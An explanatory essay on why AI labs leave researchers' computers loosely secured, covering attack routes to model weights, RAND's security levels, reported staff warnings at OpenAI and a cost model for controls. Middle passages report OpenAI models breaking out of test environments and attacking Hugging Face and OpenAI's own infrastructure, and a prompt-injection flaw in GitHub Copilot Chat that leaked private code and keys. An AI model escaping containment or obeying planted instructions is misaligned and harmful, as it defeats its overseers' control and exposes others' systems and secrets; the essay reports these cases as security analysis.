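# Why AI labs exempt researchers' computers from strict security controls

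## What endpoint hardening means for an AI researcher's computer

Endpoint hardening means restricting what a computer or phone can run, change or connect to, so that an attacker who takes it over gains less. An endpoint is a machine that a person works on, such as a laptop, as opposed to a server. Many employers routinely harden their staff's laptops. The company owns the machine, decides which programs it may run and watches it for signs of intrusion. Security advisers tell AI developers to do the same, yet many AI researchers reportedly work under security exceptions, which are recorded permissions not to follow a security rule.

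An attack on a researcher's computer matters because the computer can reach a trained AI model's weights, the very long list of numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. In Filan's interview *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Ladish, a security researcher, described removing the safety training from Meta's openly released Llama 2 for a couple of hundred dollars.

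### From the laptop to the weights

A researcher who wants to test a change in how a model learns might start by opening a laptop, fetching the current code from the team's repository and reading a chat channel where colleagues discuss which experiments worked. (This example is a composite, inferred from the tools such work needs.) The test needs a new open-source package, and installing it also installs dozens of others. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code for the user, edits several files and tries them out, often with all the researcher's permissions. The laptop is too weak to train anything large, so the researcher connects to a remote cluster of GPUs (the chips that do the training), starts the job and checks on it from home that evening.

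A researcher's laptop holds a copy of the code, notes on unpublished methods and several credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove their identity to the repository, the chat service and the cluster. An attacker can use these to steal from the lab in four steps.

1. The attacker gets code to run on the laptop, for instance through a tampered package, an out-of-date program or a deceptive message. In December 2022, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, recount, hackers replaced one component of a test version of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines it infected.
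2. The attacker collects the files and credentials already on the machine. If research code is the goal, the theft can end here.
3. With those credentials the attacker poses as the researcher to the repository, the chat service and the cluster, and looks for wider permissions.
4. The attacker copies the target out. For weights, this takes an account that can read them and a route out of the network for a very large file.

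The breach of the password-manager company LastPass began in much this way. According to RAND, the attackers got in through media software on an employee's personal computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. They eventually obtained a corporate password vault.

A laptop's value to an attacker depends on what its user is permitted to do. When RAND's experts scored methods of attack, they did not count running code on a random company device with no useful permissions as a success. Many researchers' machines do have useful permissions. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings) gives its users full access to the weights, so an attacker who takes over one of those users' machines has little more to do to reach them.

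The fourth step can still be slow if the lab limits how much data leaves its network (egress control). RAND suggests letting researchers run any code on the weights inside an environment that limits outgoing data to, say, one gigabyte per person per month. At that rate, one account would need 1,000 months to copy out a one-terabyte model, and 50 accounts, RAND's example of a maximum, would need 20 months. Compressing the model would shorten these times. Research code is too small to be protected this way, since a whole repository may fit within one month's allowance.

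Hardening targets the earlier steps of an intrusion. Allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run, makes the first step harder. Denying researchers local administrator rights, which would let them change anything on their own computers, makes it harder for an intruder to switch off the security software and stay hidden. If only managed devices (those the employer owns or enrols, and also configures and monitors) may connect, a stolen password is not enough by itself. These controls don't stop an intruder who controls an approved laptop and does only what its owner does every day.

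### The five exceptions

Five exceptions matter most for AI researchers. Both columns of gains below are inferences from how the tools and jobs work, not measurements.

| Exception | What the researcher gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Local administrator rights | Can change system settings, install drivers and fix low-level faults without waiting for the IT team | Malicious code can more easily disable security software, hide and survive a restart |
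| Free installation of software | Can try a new package or tool within minutes | Every package, tool and browser extension is another way onto the machine |
| Personal devices | One familiar machine for everything, at hand everywhere | A machine that the employer may neither update nor monitor, full of private software |
| Dual appointments (posts at a company and a university at the same time) | Students, collaborators, academic standing and a route to publication | A second set of accounts, devices and networks outside the company's control, and good pretexts for technical questions |
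| Cluster access from anywhere | Can restart a failed job at night or while travelling | Stolen credentials also work from anywhere, and a strange location raises less suspicion |

Unlike the others, the dual appointment is a term of employment, so no setting on the company's laptop can undo it. The risk is partly social. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that AI researchers work in a culture of openness, and that academic settings offer natural opportunities for someone who wants to draw information out of them.

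### What RAND asks for at each level

Whether a lab can safely make one of these exceptions depends on which attackers it is trying to keep out. RAND's 2024 study defines security levels from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can likely withstand. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and lists the measures those experts thought necessary for each level. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it. RAND's 2026 study uses the same categories of attacker and adds measures for protecting research ideas. The table lists the measures that affect researchers' own machines and where they use them.

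| Level | Attacker | Endpoint measures to protect weights (2024) | Added to protect research ideas (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Antivirus software; updates within two weeks; least privilege | Office macros off by default; intrusion detection on key endpoints |
| SL2 | A lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; encrypted disks; no private use of work devices; no unprotected Wi-Fi | Approved browser extensions only; central management of phones and laptops |
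| SL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | An inventory of all installed software; a check of each device before it joins the network; USB ports closed to unapproved devices | No personal devices for AI research; administrator access to sensitive systems only for a set task and time |
| SL4 | A state's standard operation: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Pared-down machines on the pattern of a Chromebook; strict allowlisting; limits on phones near the network | Remote work from approved fixed locations only; no external cloud coding assistants |
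| SL5 | A top state's priority operation: 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | Research with direct access to weights on an isolated network, in person | No remote work on protected ideas |

Researchers can still install software freely at SL2. At SL3, the lab must know what software is on every machine and remove any known to be problematic, but researchers don't need permission for each installation. At SL4 they do, at least on machines with sensitive access. RAND acknowledges that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. A lab at SL4 would have to put great effort into securing those platforms or build its own.

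Administrator rights do not appear in RAND's 2024 benchmarks. The nearest measure is the principle of least privilege at SL1, which gives users the lowest permissions they need based on a few broad roles, such as "engineering". A lab could give every engineer full control of a laptop and still argue that it complies. The 2026 study comes closer to covering administrator rights at its third level, where staff do routine work from low-privilege accounts and switch to higher ones only for specific tasks on sensitive systems.

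The 2024 study's SL3 benchmark allows a personal phone or laptop on the network if it meets similar security rules, whereas the 2026 study's benchmark bars personal devices from any work on protected ideas, even through a remote desktop. SL2 already requires a virtual private network and a hardware security key for remote access to weights or the code that handles them. A researcher with both can still log in from a hotel, which only the fourth level of the 2026 study rules out.

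Much of what makes SL4 strict applies to devices "with sensitive access", which need not include every company laptop. RAND would also reduce the number of people with such access. Its SL3 benchmark allows 100 people to run arbitrary code on the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. As far as protecting the weights goes, a lab that kept to those numbers could lock down a few dozen or a few hundred machines and put looser controls on the rest. Anyone considering an exception therefore needs to know early on whether the laptop can reach the weights.

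These benchmarks are pooled expert judgement, and RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. They differed on the details of SL3 and disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5, most of all about measures they expected to significantly harm productivity, collaboration and culture. The benchmarks in the lower rows of the table are therefore less authoritative than those in the upper rows, and they would also affect researchers the most.

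### Ideas are harder to confine than weights

Keeping weights off laptops removes whole classes of attack. No similar measure protects what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are in code on developers' drives, in design documents, in chat logs and in people's heads. They can also be very small. Participants in the study's workshop said that some of the most important ones, such as the attention mechanism central to today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

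An AI lab's training methods are worth stealing because, unlike a single stolen model, they can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. According to one study, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Using a stolen method takes chips, data and engineers, so it is of little use to an amateur but very valuable to a rival lab or a state.

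Hardening ordinary laptops matters more when the secrets include research insights as well as model weights, because a researcher who never touches the weights may still have the company's best ideas on the machine. The study treats some spread of insights across endpoints as unavoidable and lists compromised endpoints among the primary threats. But hardening also addresses less of the problem. The 20 experts consulted for the study worried most about human intelligence, meaning bribery, planted job candidates and friendly conversation that draws out secrets, and a locked-down laptop can't stop a researcher from revealing secrets in conversation. The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which limits how many people know the whole and how many machines hold it.

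Coding agents add a newer route, because an assistant that can search a company's entire codebase may show a user code that the user has no permission to open. Outsiders can exploit such tools too. In 2025 researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a widely used assistant, that let an attacker extract source code and access keys from private repositories by planting instructions for the assistant to follow. The proposed fourth level bans external cloud assistants for sensitive work. This rule would presumably be easier to follow at an AI lab than at most companies, because the lab could run its own model in-house, but that assistant could still show users code they aren't allowed to open.

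### How little outsiders know

AI labs say little in public about how they configure their researchers' machines. One of the few direct remarks comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group of about 40 people working towards SL5. Thiergart said in a May 2025 talk that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected labs to move them back into data centres (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). Thiergart did not name any labs or give numbers. The copies on laptops may well be of smaller or compressed models, since RAND put the largest models at terabytes even in 2024, but this is a guess.

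If the remark is right, some labs then fell short of SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. In the same talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some much lower, and added that nobody states this publicly. The two claims are only loosely consistent, since a lab can meet most of a level's requirements and still miss the one that matters most for preventing theft. Both claims are a year and a half old, and labs may have tightened their security since.

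RAND had better access than most and is careful on the same point. It accepts that companies hold security information they cannot responsibly share, and its interviews do not reveal which lab does what. Even for the two lowest levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures.

The remaining evidence is patchy. Some labs publish accounts of their own controls, such as Anthropic's on allowlisting. These are first-hand, but the company chooses what to include and may leave out exceptions to its policy. Staff warnings, such as those at OpenAI, can reveal gaps that a company would not publicize, but they usually reflect one person's view at one time. People who have worked in or alongside lab security teams, like Ladish and Thiergart, speak more freely in talks and interviews but rarely give names or figures. Evidence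 from other industries is fuller and often better measured, but it describes people whose work may differ from an AI researcher's in the ways that matter, such as how often they need to install new packages or reconfigure their machines.

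## Why labs leave the exceptions in place

At least one leading lab kept loose controls after repeated warnings from its own staff. Five factors could explain why such warnings change so little. Researchers notice immediately when a control slows them down, but nobody sees the thefts it prevents. Security teams are held responsible for breaches but not for delays to research. Outsiders bear much of the harm from stolen weights, competition pushes labs to work quickly, and many working habits come from universities. All five are inferences about how research companies behave. OpenAI is the best case for testing them because the press has covered its internal security disputes in the most detail. That reporting mostly concerns shared code, documents and test systems, and it does not establish which researchers have administrator rights on their laptops.

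### The warnings at OpenAI

Reuters spoke to five people familiar with OpenAI's practices for a November 2026 report, which AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They said employees raised security concerns with top leaders and the board even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some became convinced that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

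Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could also see the technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. Much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. The repository's density may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it for them. Such wide access makes every loosely controlled laptop more dangerous, because if 500 people can read the same code, a thief needs to compromise only the most careless of them.

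According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of the Reuters report, three of the sources said that researchers' changes to internal tools for testing models did not always go through a security review. This complaint comes closer to describing a security exception for researchers.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is among the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. OpenAI also told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. The company says its internal tools now get regular reviews (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings*, 2026). Both sides could be right, since the sources largely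 describe past practice and the company describes the present. The sources' accounts do not show that any secrets leaked as a result.

The New York Times had reported other warnings in September 2026, in an article that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Two employees had e-mailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The newspaper saw the employees' warnings, but the claim that no new security measures followed comes from the employees. Months after the warnings, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations.

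These e-mails were about containing a model during tests, but the same article also describes weaknesses in the company's infrastructure that could let outsiders in. Independent security researchers told the New York Times that they had found bugs exposing employees' internal communications, and other flaws that would have let them see the company's code and users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their findings. According to an automated summary above The Straits Times' copy of the article (2026), the company says it is committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems. In one such case, the security startup Hacktron reached OpenAI's internal monorepo in under 72 hours, starting from a bug in the company's community forum, according to Plumb (2026) in *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*.

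Stricter controls on researchers' laptops would probably have done little about either problem. A model that escapes from a test system does not need a laptop, and Hacktron got in through online services and employee accounts. The two reports are more useful as evidence of how OpenAI's management weighed security against speed.

### Visible costs and invisible thefts

When a security rule stops a researcher from installing a package, the researcher knows within seconds and their manager may hear about it the same day, but nobody can point to a theft that the rule prevented.

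Even several years of experience may not correct this imbalance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab has a 5% chance of a serious theft each year and that stricter controls on researchers' computers would halve this to 2.5%. The chance of five years with no theft is about 77% without the controls (0.95^5) and about 88% with them (0.975^5). So a lab that refused the controls would most likely have five years without a theft and conclude that it had been right. It could also reach that conclusion after a theft, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place and the lab may never find out.

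Labs also tend to decide on exceptions one at a time. Each request comes with a named project and a deadline, while the risk it adds is small and hard to estimate. If hundreds of laptops with the same access are already exempt, refusing one more exemption barely hinders an attacker, who can target another laptop. A manager can therefore approve every request for a sensible reason and end up with no effective control.

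OpenAI's history fits this pattern fairly well. Employees warned about what might happen, but the biggest reported changes came in 2025 and 2026, after highly visible events. A more charitable explanation for part of the delay is that OpenAI's research was worth less to a foreign state before ChatGPT. Reuters notes that the technology became a strategic asset for the United States only after the launch. Management may have been right to spend less on protecting the research in 2022, and slow to notice when its value rose.

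### Who answers for a breach and who for a delay

A security chief who approves an exception may lose their job if an attacker exploits it, but if the chief refuses and a training run starts a week late, the research director has to explain the delay. This gives the security team good reason to ask for more control than the lab needs.

The security team doesn't bear the consequences of delay, so it has an incentive to favor strict controls. On its own, this incentive would lead to fewer exceptions, but it can indirectly help preserve them by giving researchers a reason to dismiss the team's advice as excessive, sometimes correctly. The dispute then goes to an executive, who hears about a vague risk from the security team and a missed deadline from the researchers. If the board judges that executive mainly by what the lab releases, the exception stays.

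The e-mails at OpenAI are consistent with this account. Executives cited the release schedule, and the earlier warnings that Reuters described also went to top leaders and the board. The incentive may have changed in 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, recently took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems, according to two of the people who spoke to Reuters. Sottiaux is now presumably accountable for both product delays and security breaches. Someone with both jobs may weigh the two more evenly, or may simply put the product first. Neither news report covers what OpenAI's security team recommended for researchers' computers, so the OpenAI case is weak evidence about laptop exceptions in particular.

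### Harm to outsiders and the race with rivals

A lab whose weights are stolen still has its own copy. It may lose customers and part of its lead, but the rest of the harm falls on the victims of whatever the thief does with the model. Economists call this kind of harm to others an externality. A lab that considers only its own losses will protect its weights too little, even if it estimates the risk correctly.

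Let *p* be the amount by which a control lowers the yearly chance of theft, *L* the lab's own loss from a theft, *H* the harm to everyone else and *C* the control's yearly cost. The control is worth its cost to the lab if *pL* is greater than *C*, and to society as a whole if *p*(*L* + *H*) is greater than *C*. Suppose *p* is one percentage point, *L* is $500 million and *H* is $5 billion (these figures are also invented). The control then saves the lab an expected $5 million a year and saves society as a whole, including the lab, $55 million. If the control costs $20 million a year, the lab would reject it even though society would benefit from it.

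Externalities explain weak protection of weights better than weak protection of research ideas, because much of the damage falls on the lab itself when a competitor steals a reusable training method. The complaints that Reuters reported were mostly about code and research documents, which OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to protect, so externalities alone cannot explain why it left that material so widely readable.

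Competition may supply the missing part. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from the country's greatest adversaries. One way to make sense of this is to ask whom a lab is racing. If a foreign state steals OpenAI's methods, Google and Anthropic face a stronger foreign competitor too, and OpenAI's position relative to them may barely change. If OpenAI alone loses a month to new controls, it falls a month behind both. (This is an inference. The part of DePue's post that Reuters quoted does not go into it.)

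The same logic can keep security lax across a whole industry. Suppose two labs are level, and a set of controls would slow either one by three weeks a year. If both adopt the controls, they stay level and are both safer, but if only one does, it falls three weeks behind. Whatever its rival does, each lab gains three weeks by going without the controls, and if each values those weeks more than its own share of the added safety, neither will adopt them. A rule that binds both labs or a shock that frightens both could change that. This reasoning also depends on the controls causing a delay of about three weeks, and a lab that makes this argument should be able to explain how it estimated the delay.

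Of the five incentives, rivalry has the most direct support at OpenAI, from the staff members' impressions, DePue's remark and the executives' reported answer about release dates. None of this evidence is neutral. Most of it comes from people who disagreed with management, and DePue was describing AI leaders' motives from a researcher's position. Reuters adds that extra layers of security could delay research and possibly complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company temporarily slowed its own work after the Hugging Face attack.

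### Habits from the universities

Many AI researchers trained in university departments, where people often run their own machines, install what they need and share code freely. A young lab that hires them may adopt these habits without anyone deciding to. When the lab later introduces a security policy, the permissions researchers already have become exceptions to it. Leaving these exceptions in place is easier than arguing with each person who relies on them.

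The open culture that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe in AI research fits this explanation, as does the wide circulation of documents within OpenAI. But according to Reuters, as reported by EconoTimes, the labs' comparatively open research practices also help them recruit and encourage creative work. A lab may therefore keep these practices because they are still useful, not just out of habit.

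The monorepo is also weak evidence for an academic origin. Plumb notes that a single repository makes it easier to work across a whole codebase, which would appeal to any software company. None of the reporting on OpenAI traces its arrangements to universities, so an academic origin is the least supported of the five explanations. It may apply better to personal devices and university posts, which more closely resemble academic life.

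### What moved OpenAI's management

OpenAI has tightened its security substantially at least twice, and both times a visible event came first.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted who could see certain projects, introduced fingerprint scans for some rooms and begun to block outbound internet connections by default, so staff needed approval for each new one. According to that report, OpenAI sped up this work after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

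Restricting access to projects and network connections does not stop distillation, since a rival can collect a model's outputs by using the product like any other customer. DeepSeek's success seems to have mattered mainly because it made losing a technical lead easy to imagine. It also gave OpenAI's management a competitive reason for security. Controls had looked like a handicap when management thought of its rivals as faster American labs, but secrecy came to look like a way to stay ahead because a rival might be copying OpenAI's work.

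Denying connections by default also burdens researchers. A job that needs data or a package from a new address may fail until someone approves the connection. OpenAI was evidently willing to inconvenience researchers somewhat when the company itself felt threatened. The number of exceptions it then granted is not public.

The second tightening came in August 2026, the month after the attack on Hugging Face. One person told Reuters that Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said that 25% of its *product* engineers took part in a "security sprint" to find and fix weaknesses. Both reports probably describe the same effort. If so, the word "sprint" suggests the assignment was temporary, and we can't tell from the figure how many people took part or for how long. The figure also measures only engineers'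 time, so it isn't evidence that researchers lost any permissions.

The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the attack prompted management to act. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked a wider set of changes to the breach and to OpenAI's finding that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking skill. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender’s Window* that the agents had penetrated OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as another company's production systems, and that accumulated shortcuts in every company's software hide significant flaws.

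The attack changed several of the incentives. OpenAI could not overlook it, and the harm to an outsider brought the company public scrutiny. The attack also demonstrated the company's weaknesses to management, which years of memos had not done. In November 2026 OpenAI announced another sprint, in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral will work alongside OpenAI's teams and use its models to look for weaknesses. The company has not said whether any of this work covers administrator rights or software on researchers' laptops.

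### The hidden recorder

In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Saudi national, then an engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The charge is an allegation, and the case was still open in early November. According to a court filing, the engineer also used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to learn which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reported that the engineer was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. The engineer's lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

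Several former employees told Reuters that the discovery did not surprise them, but the case is a poor argument for locking down laptops. Stricter laptop controls would not have prevented the alleged recording, because an engineer with a valid pass can carry a hidden recorder into the building and use it without touching the company's computers. They would not have stopped the alleged searches either, if the engineer used an approved tool with an ordinary employee's permissions. Limiting which documents the tool shows each employee might have helped. Radar Digital points out that nobody has shown that the practices Reuters described caused the incident.

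### Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind

Other labs face the same rivals and hire from the same pool of researchers, so they probably have the same incentives as OpenAI. The Financial Times surveyed the labs' defences against espionage in November 2026, relying on a person familiar with each company's plans. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the survey's findings.

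OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and someone who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI has run its corporate security since August 2025. Its offices have turnstiles and closed-off "tented spaces", with different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, controls access and monitors for insider threats. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building closed to other employees, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

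These measures weaken any claim that competition makes strict security impossible, since all three companies are competing and have reportedly accepted some inconvenience. But they are also what one would expect from the first incentive. Passing through a turnstile takes seconds, and Meta's rule falls mainly on people outside the lab. A ban on unapproved software would interrupt a researcher trying to get an experiment running, but neither of these measures does. A lab can therefore become much stricter about entry while leaving its researchers' computers alone. Anthropic's published account of allowlisting is rare public evidence about the computers themselves.

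Contrary to the worry about public offerings, Anthropic's plans to sell shares also gave its management a stronger reason to invest in security than a private company's management has. In its filing before its November 2026 listing, Constantin reports, the company told investors that people using false identities had sought jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that states and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Because Anthropic has described these threats to shareholders, it will find it harder to call a later theft unforeseeable. However, the warnings do not by themselves change the security settings on any laptop.

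Google DeepMind is the hardest of the four to place because less is publicly known about its measures. It belongs to a much older and larger company, so its researchers may have started with corporate rules for their computers that a young lab like OpenAI had to add later. They may equally have negotiated exceptions to those rules.

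## Putting a number on lost research time

A lab can estimate how much time its researchers lose to a control by counting how often it blocks something a user tries to do and multiplying that count by the average delay. This needs little more than the control's logs and a few weeks of asking people how long they waited. Without such an estimate, a manager deciding whether to grant an exception has only the researchers' irritation and the security team's warnings to consider.

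### From blocks to hours

A lab needs to measure or estimate six things:

1. Blocks per person per week. Some allowlisting tools can log what they would have blocked without blocking it, so the lab can count before it enforces anything. It should count researchers separately, because an average that includes the finance department will probably be too low.
2. The share of blocks that users resolve themselves, for instance by confirming that they meant to run a program.
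3. Minutes lost per block, with separate figures for blocks that users resolve and blocks that need someone else's help.
4. Waiting time. A four-hour wait for approval rarely costs four hours of work, because the researcher can usually do something else. If they get three quarters as much done in the meantime, the wait costs one hour.
5. Idle GPU time, when a block stops a job and no other job can use the chips.
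6. One-off rollout work, such as writing the rules and fixing what breaks in the first weeks. The lab should spread this over the years it expects to keep the control.

The first four give the minutes that one person loses in a week:

*B* × [*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*]

Here *B* is the number of blocks, *s* is the share that users resolve themselves, *a* is the minutes each of those takes, and *b* is the minutes lost on each of the others, including the unproductive part of any wait. The lab then multiplies the result by the number of researchers and the cost of their time, and adds the cost of the chips and the rollout.

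### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption. The design-software company Figma has published block rates for its own staff, but AI researchers may run unfamiliar programs much more often.

Suppose a security control blocks a researcher four times a week, and the researcher resolves 90% of the blocks in one minute each and loses 30 minutes on each of the rest. The weekly loss is 4 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30), which is 15.6 minutes, or 0.65% of a 40-hour week. If the lab has 500 researchers who each cost it $1 million a year, the lost time is worth $3.25 million a year. If a serious theft would cost the lab $1 billion, the control pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of that theft by at least 0.325 percentage points.

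The table shows how the result changes with the number of blocks and the way the lab handles them.

| Blocks a week | How researchers resolve them | Time lost per researcher per week | Share of 40 hours | Yearly cost | Cut in yearly risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% alone in 1 minute, the rest in 10 | 7.6 minutes | 0.32% | $1.6 million | 0.16 points |
| 4 | 90% alone in 1 minute, the rest in 30 | 15.6 minutes | 0.65% | $3.25 million | 0.325 points |
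| 4 | All take 30 minutes | 2 hours | 5% | $25 million | 2.5 points |
| 40 | 90% alone in 1 minute, the rest in 30 | 2.6 hours | 6.5% | $32.5 million | 3.25 points |
| 40 | All take 30 minutes | 20 hours | 50% | $250 million | 25 points |

How a lab handles blocks matters about as much as how many there are. In the 15.6-minute case, the few blocks that need help account for 12 minutes, so a faster help desk saves more time than removing every one-minute block would.

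The previous section's invented lab had a 5% yearly chance of a serious theft, which stricter controls would halve. That is a cut of 2.5 percentage points. It would easily justify a loss of 0.65% and would only just justify one of 5%, but it would not justify 6.5%. The two rival labs in the same section each expected controls to cost them three weeks a year, or 5.8% of their time, about nine times the 0.65% case. A lab that expects a delay of that size is assuming either very frequent blocks or slow approvals, and it can check both. (Lost hours also delay a release only if they fall on work that the release is waiting for.)

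An average can hide which researchers have the strongest case for an exception. If 50 of the 500 researchers hit 40 blocks a week and the other 450 hit none, the average is still four, but those 50 lose 6.5% of their time. The lab could fix their problem and leave the control in place for everyone else.

By the same arithmetic, exempting one researcher who loses 0.65% of their time saves $6,500 a year. The exemption is worth granting only if it raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft by less than about 1 in 154,000. For a researcher who hits 40 blocks, the limit is about 1 in 15,400. Nobody can measure risks this small directly, so the security team has to justify the control by showing that it closes an attack route that other controls leave open.

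### Chips, approvals and rollout

The $3.25 million covers only the researchers' time. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, a block that stops a job on 1,000 GPUs for eight hours overnight wastes $20,000, which is equal to the cost of 40 hours of a researcher's time. One such failure a week across the lab would add about $1 million a year. A lab can avoid much of this cost by letting other jobs use the idle chips, or by checking a job's software before the job starts.

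Answering the requests also takes staff time. If 500 researchers each need help with 0.4 blocks a week, the help desk gets 200 requests a week. At ten minutes each, they take 33 hours, most of one person's working week. If that person costs $500,000 a year, the lab spends about another $420,000 a year. Five engineers at the same pay working on the rollout for six months cost $1.25 million, or about $420,000 a year over three years. These additions bring the total to about $5.1 million, so the control has to cut the risk by about 0.5 percentage points to pay for itself.

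### Costs that the formula misses

A researcher who clears a block in one minute may need much longer to get back into the problem. If each block takes away another ten minutes of concentration, four blocks a week use up 55.6 minutes instead of 15.6, or 2.3% of the week, and the break-even point rises from 0.325 to almost 1.2 percentage points. The logs don't capture this recovery time, and its true length is unknown, but it could matter more than everything they do record.

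No one appears to have published a measurement of this restart time for AI researchers, or of how much of their week they spend on security work. Figures for interrupted office workers are a doubtful substitute, because a phone call pulls someone away to a different subject, whereas a block usually concerns the task they were already doing. A lab could roughly estimate its own restart time by measuring the time between a block and the researcher's next command or code change.

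Abandoned experiments are harder to count. A researcher who expects a new package to need approval may never try it, so no block will appear in the logs. Interviews can uncover some of these cases, though people may blame the control for ideas they would have dropped anyway. Logs can also overcount disruptions by including blocked background programs that nobody needed.

Salary may also understate the value of the lost time, since a lab that gives a researcher expensive chips presumably expects the work to be worth more than the salary. If it is worth three times as much, every break-even figure in the table triples. Harm to outsiders, if the lab counts it, lowers the figures. Adding the $5 billion of outside harm from the previous section's example would lower the cut needed from 0.325 to about 0.05 percentage points.

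### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

People who ignore security advice may have judged this trade-off more accurately than the people who give it. Cormac Herley's *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) is the best-known statement of that view. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that advice does more harm than good unless the effort of following it is less than Δ*p* × *H*, where Δ*p* is how much the advice reduces the chance of harm and *H* is the size of that harm. This is the same comparison as the break-even above.

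For ordinary internet users, following security advice can take far more time than it saves. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time, advice that stops it completely saves time overall only if following it takes less than a second a day. Herley estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. At ten hours per victim, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. A user who spent a minute a day checking web addresses would lose 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as much. Banks also usually refunded stolen money, so users had even less to gain from checking.

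The argument depends on each victim's loss being small and separate from everyone else's. An AI lab is different because one researcher's stolen credential may lead to the theft of the company's main asset, the model weights. Suppose each of 500 laptops has a 0.01% chance a year of leading to that theft. Each researcher would be right to think that their own laptop will almost certainly not be the cause, but the company's chance of losing the weights is about 5% a year (1 − 0.9999^500, if the risks are independent).

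With the larger loss, the time limit from Herley's formula is much higher. A control that cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion theft by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 million, or $2,000 per researcher. That equals four hours of each researcher's time a year, or about a minute per working day. Herley's conclusion therefore does not hold for many controls on machines that can reach the weights. Some controls still fail his test, such as one that takes 15.6 minutes a week, or about three minutes per working day, and cuts the chance of theft by only 0.1 points. On a laptop that can reach neither the weights nor valuable research, the possible loss is small and his conclusion may well hold.

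Herley's explanation of behaviour carries over better. A researcher who follows the rules gives up their own time, while the company gets most of the benefit, much as banks got most of the benefit of avoiding fraud. Owning shares in the company narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Herley also pointed out that each new rule uses up some of the same limited effort (the "compliance budget"), so people who comply with one may neglect another. He wanted security teams to set priorities and withdraw rules that no longer help, but he didn't mean that people could ignore security policies.

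A large possible loss does not justify every control. A strong password gives no protection against a program that records keystrokes, however valuable the account is. Herley complained that security experts tend to quote the worst case when they should multiply it by its probability. A security chief makes the same mistake by telling a lab that theft would cost $1 billion without estimating how much the proposed control would reduce the chance of theft.

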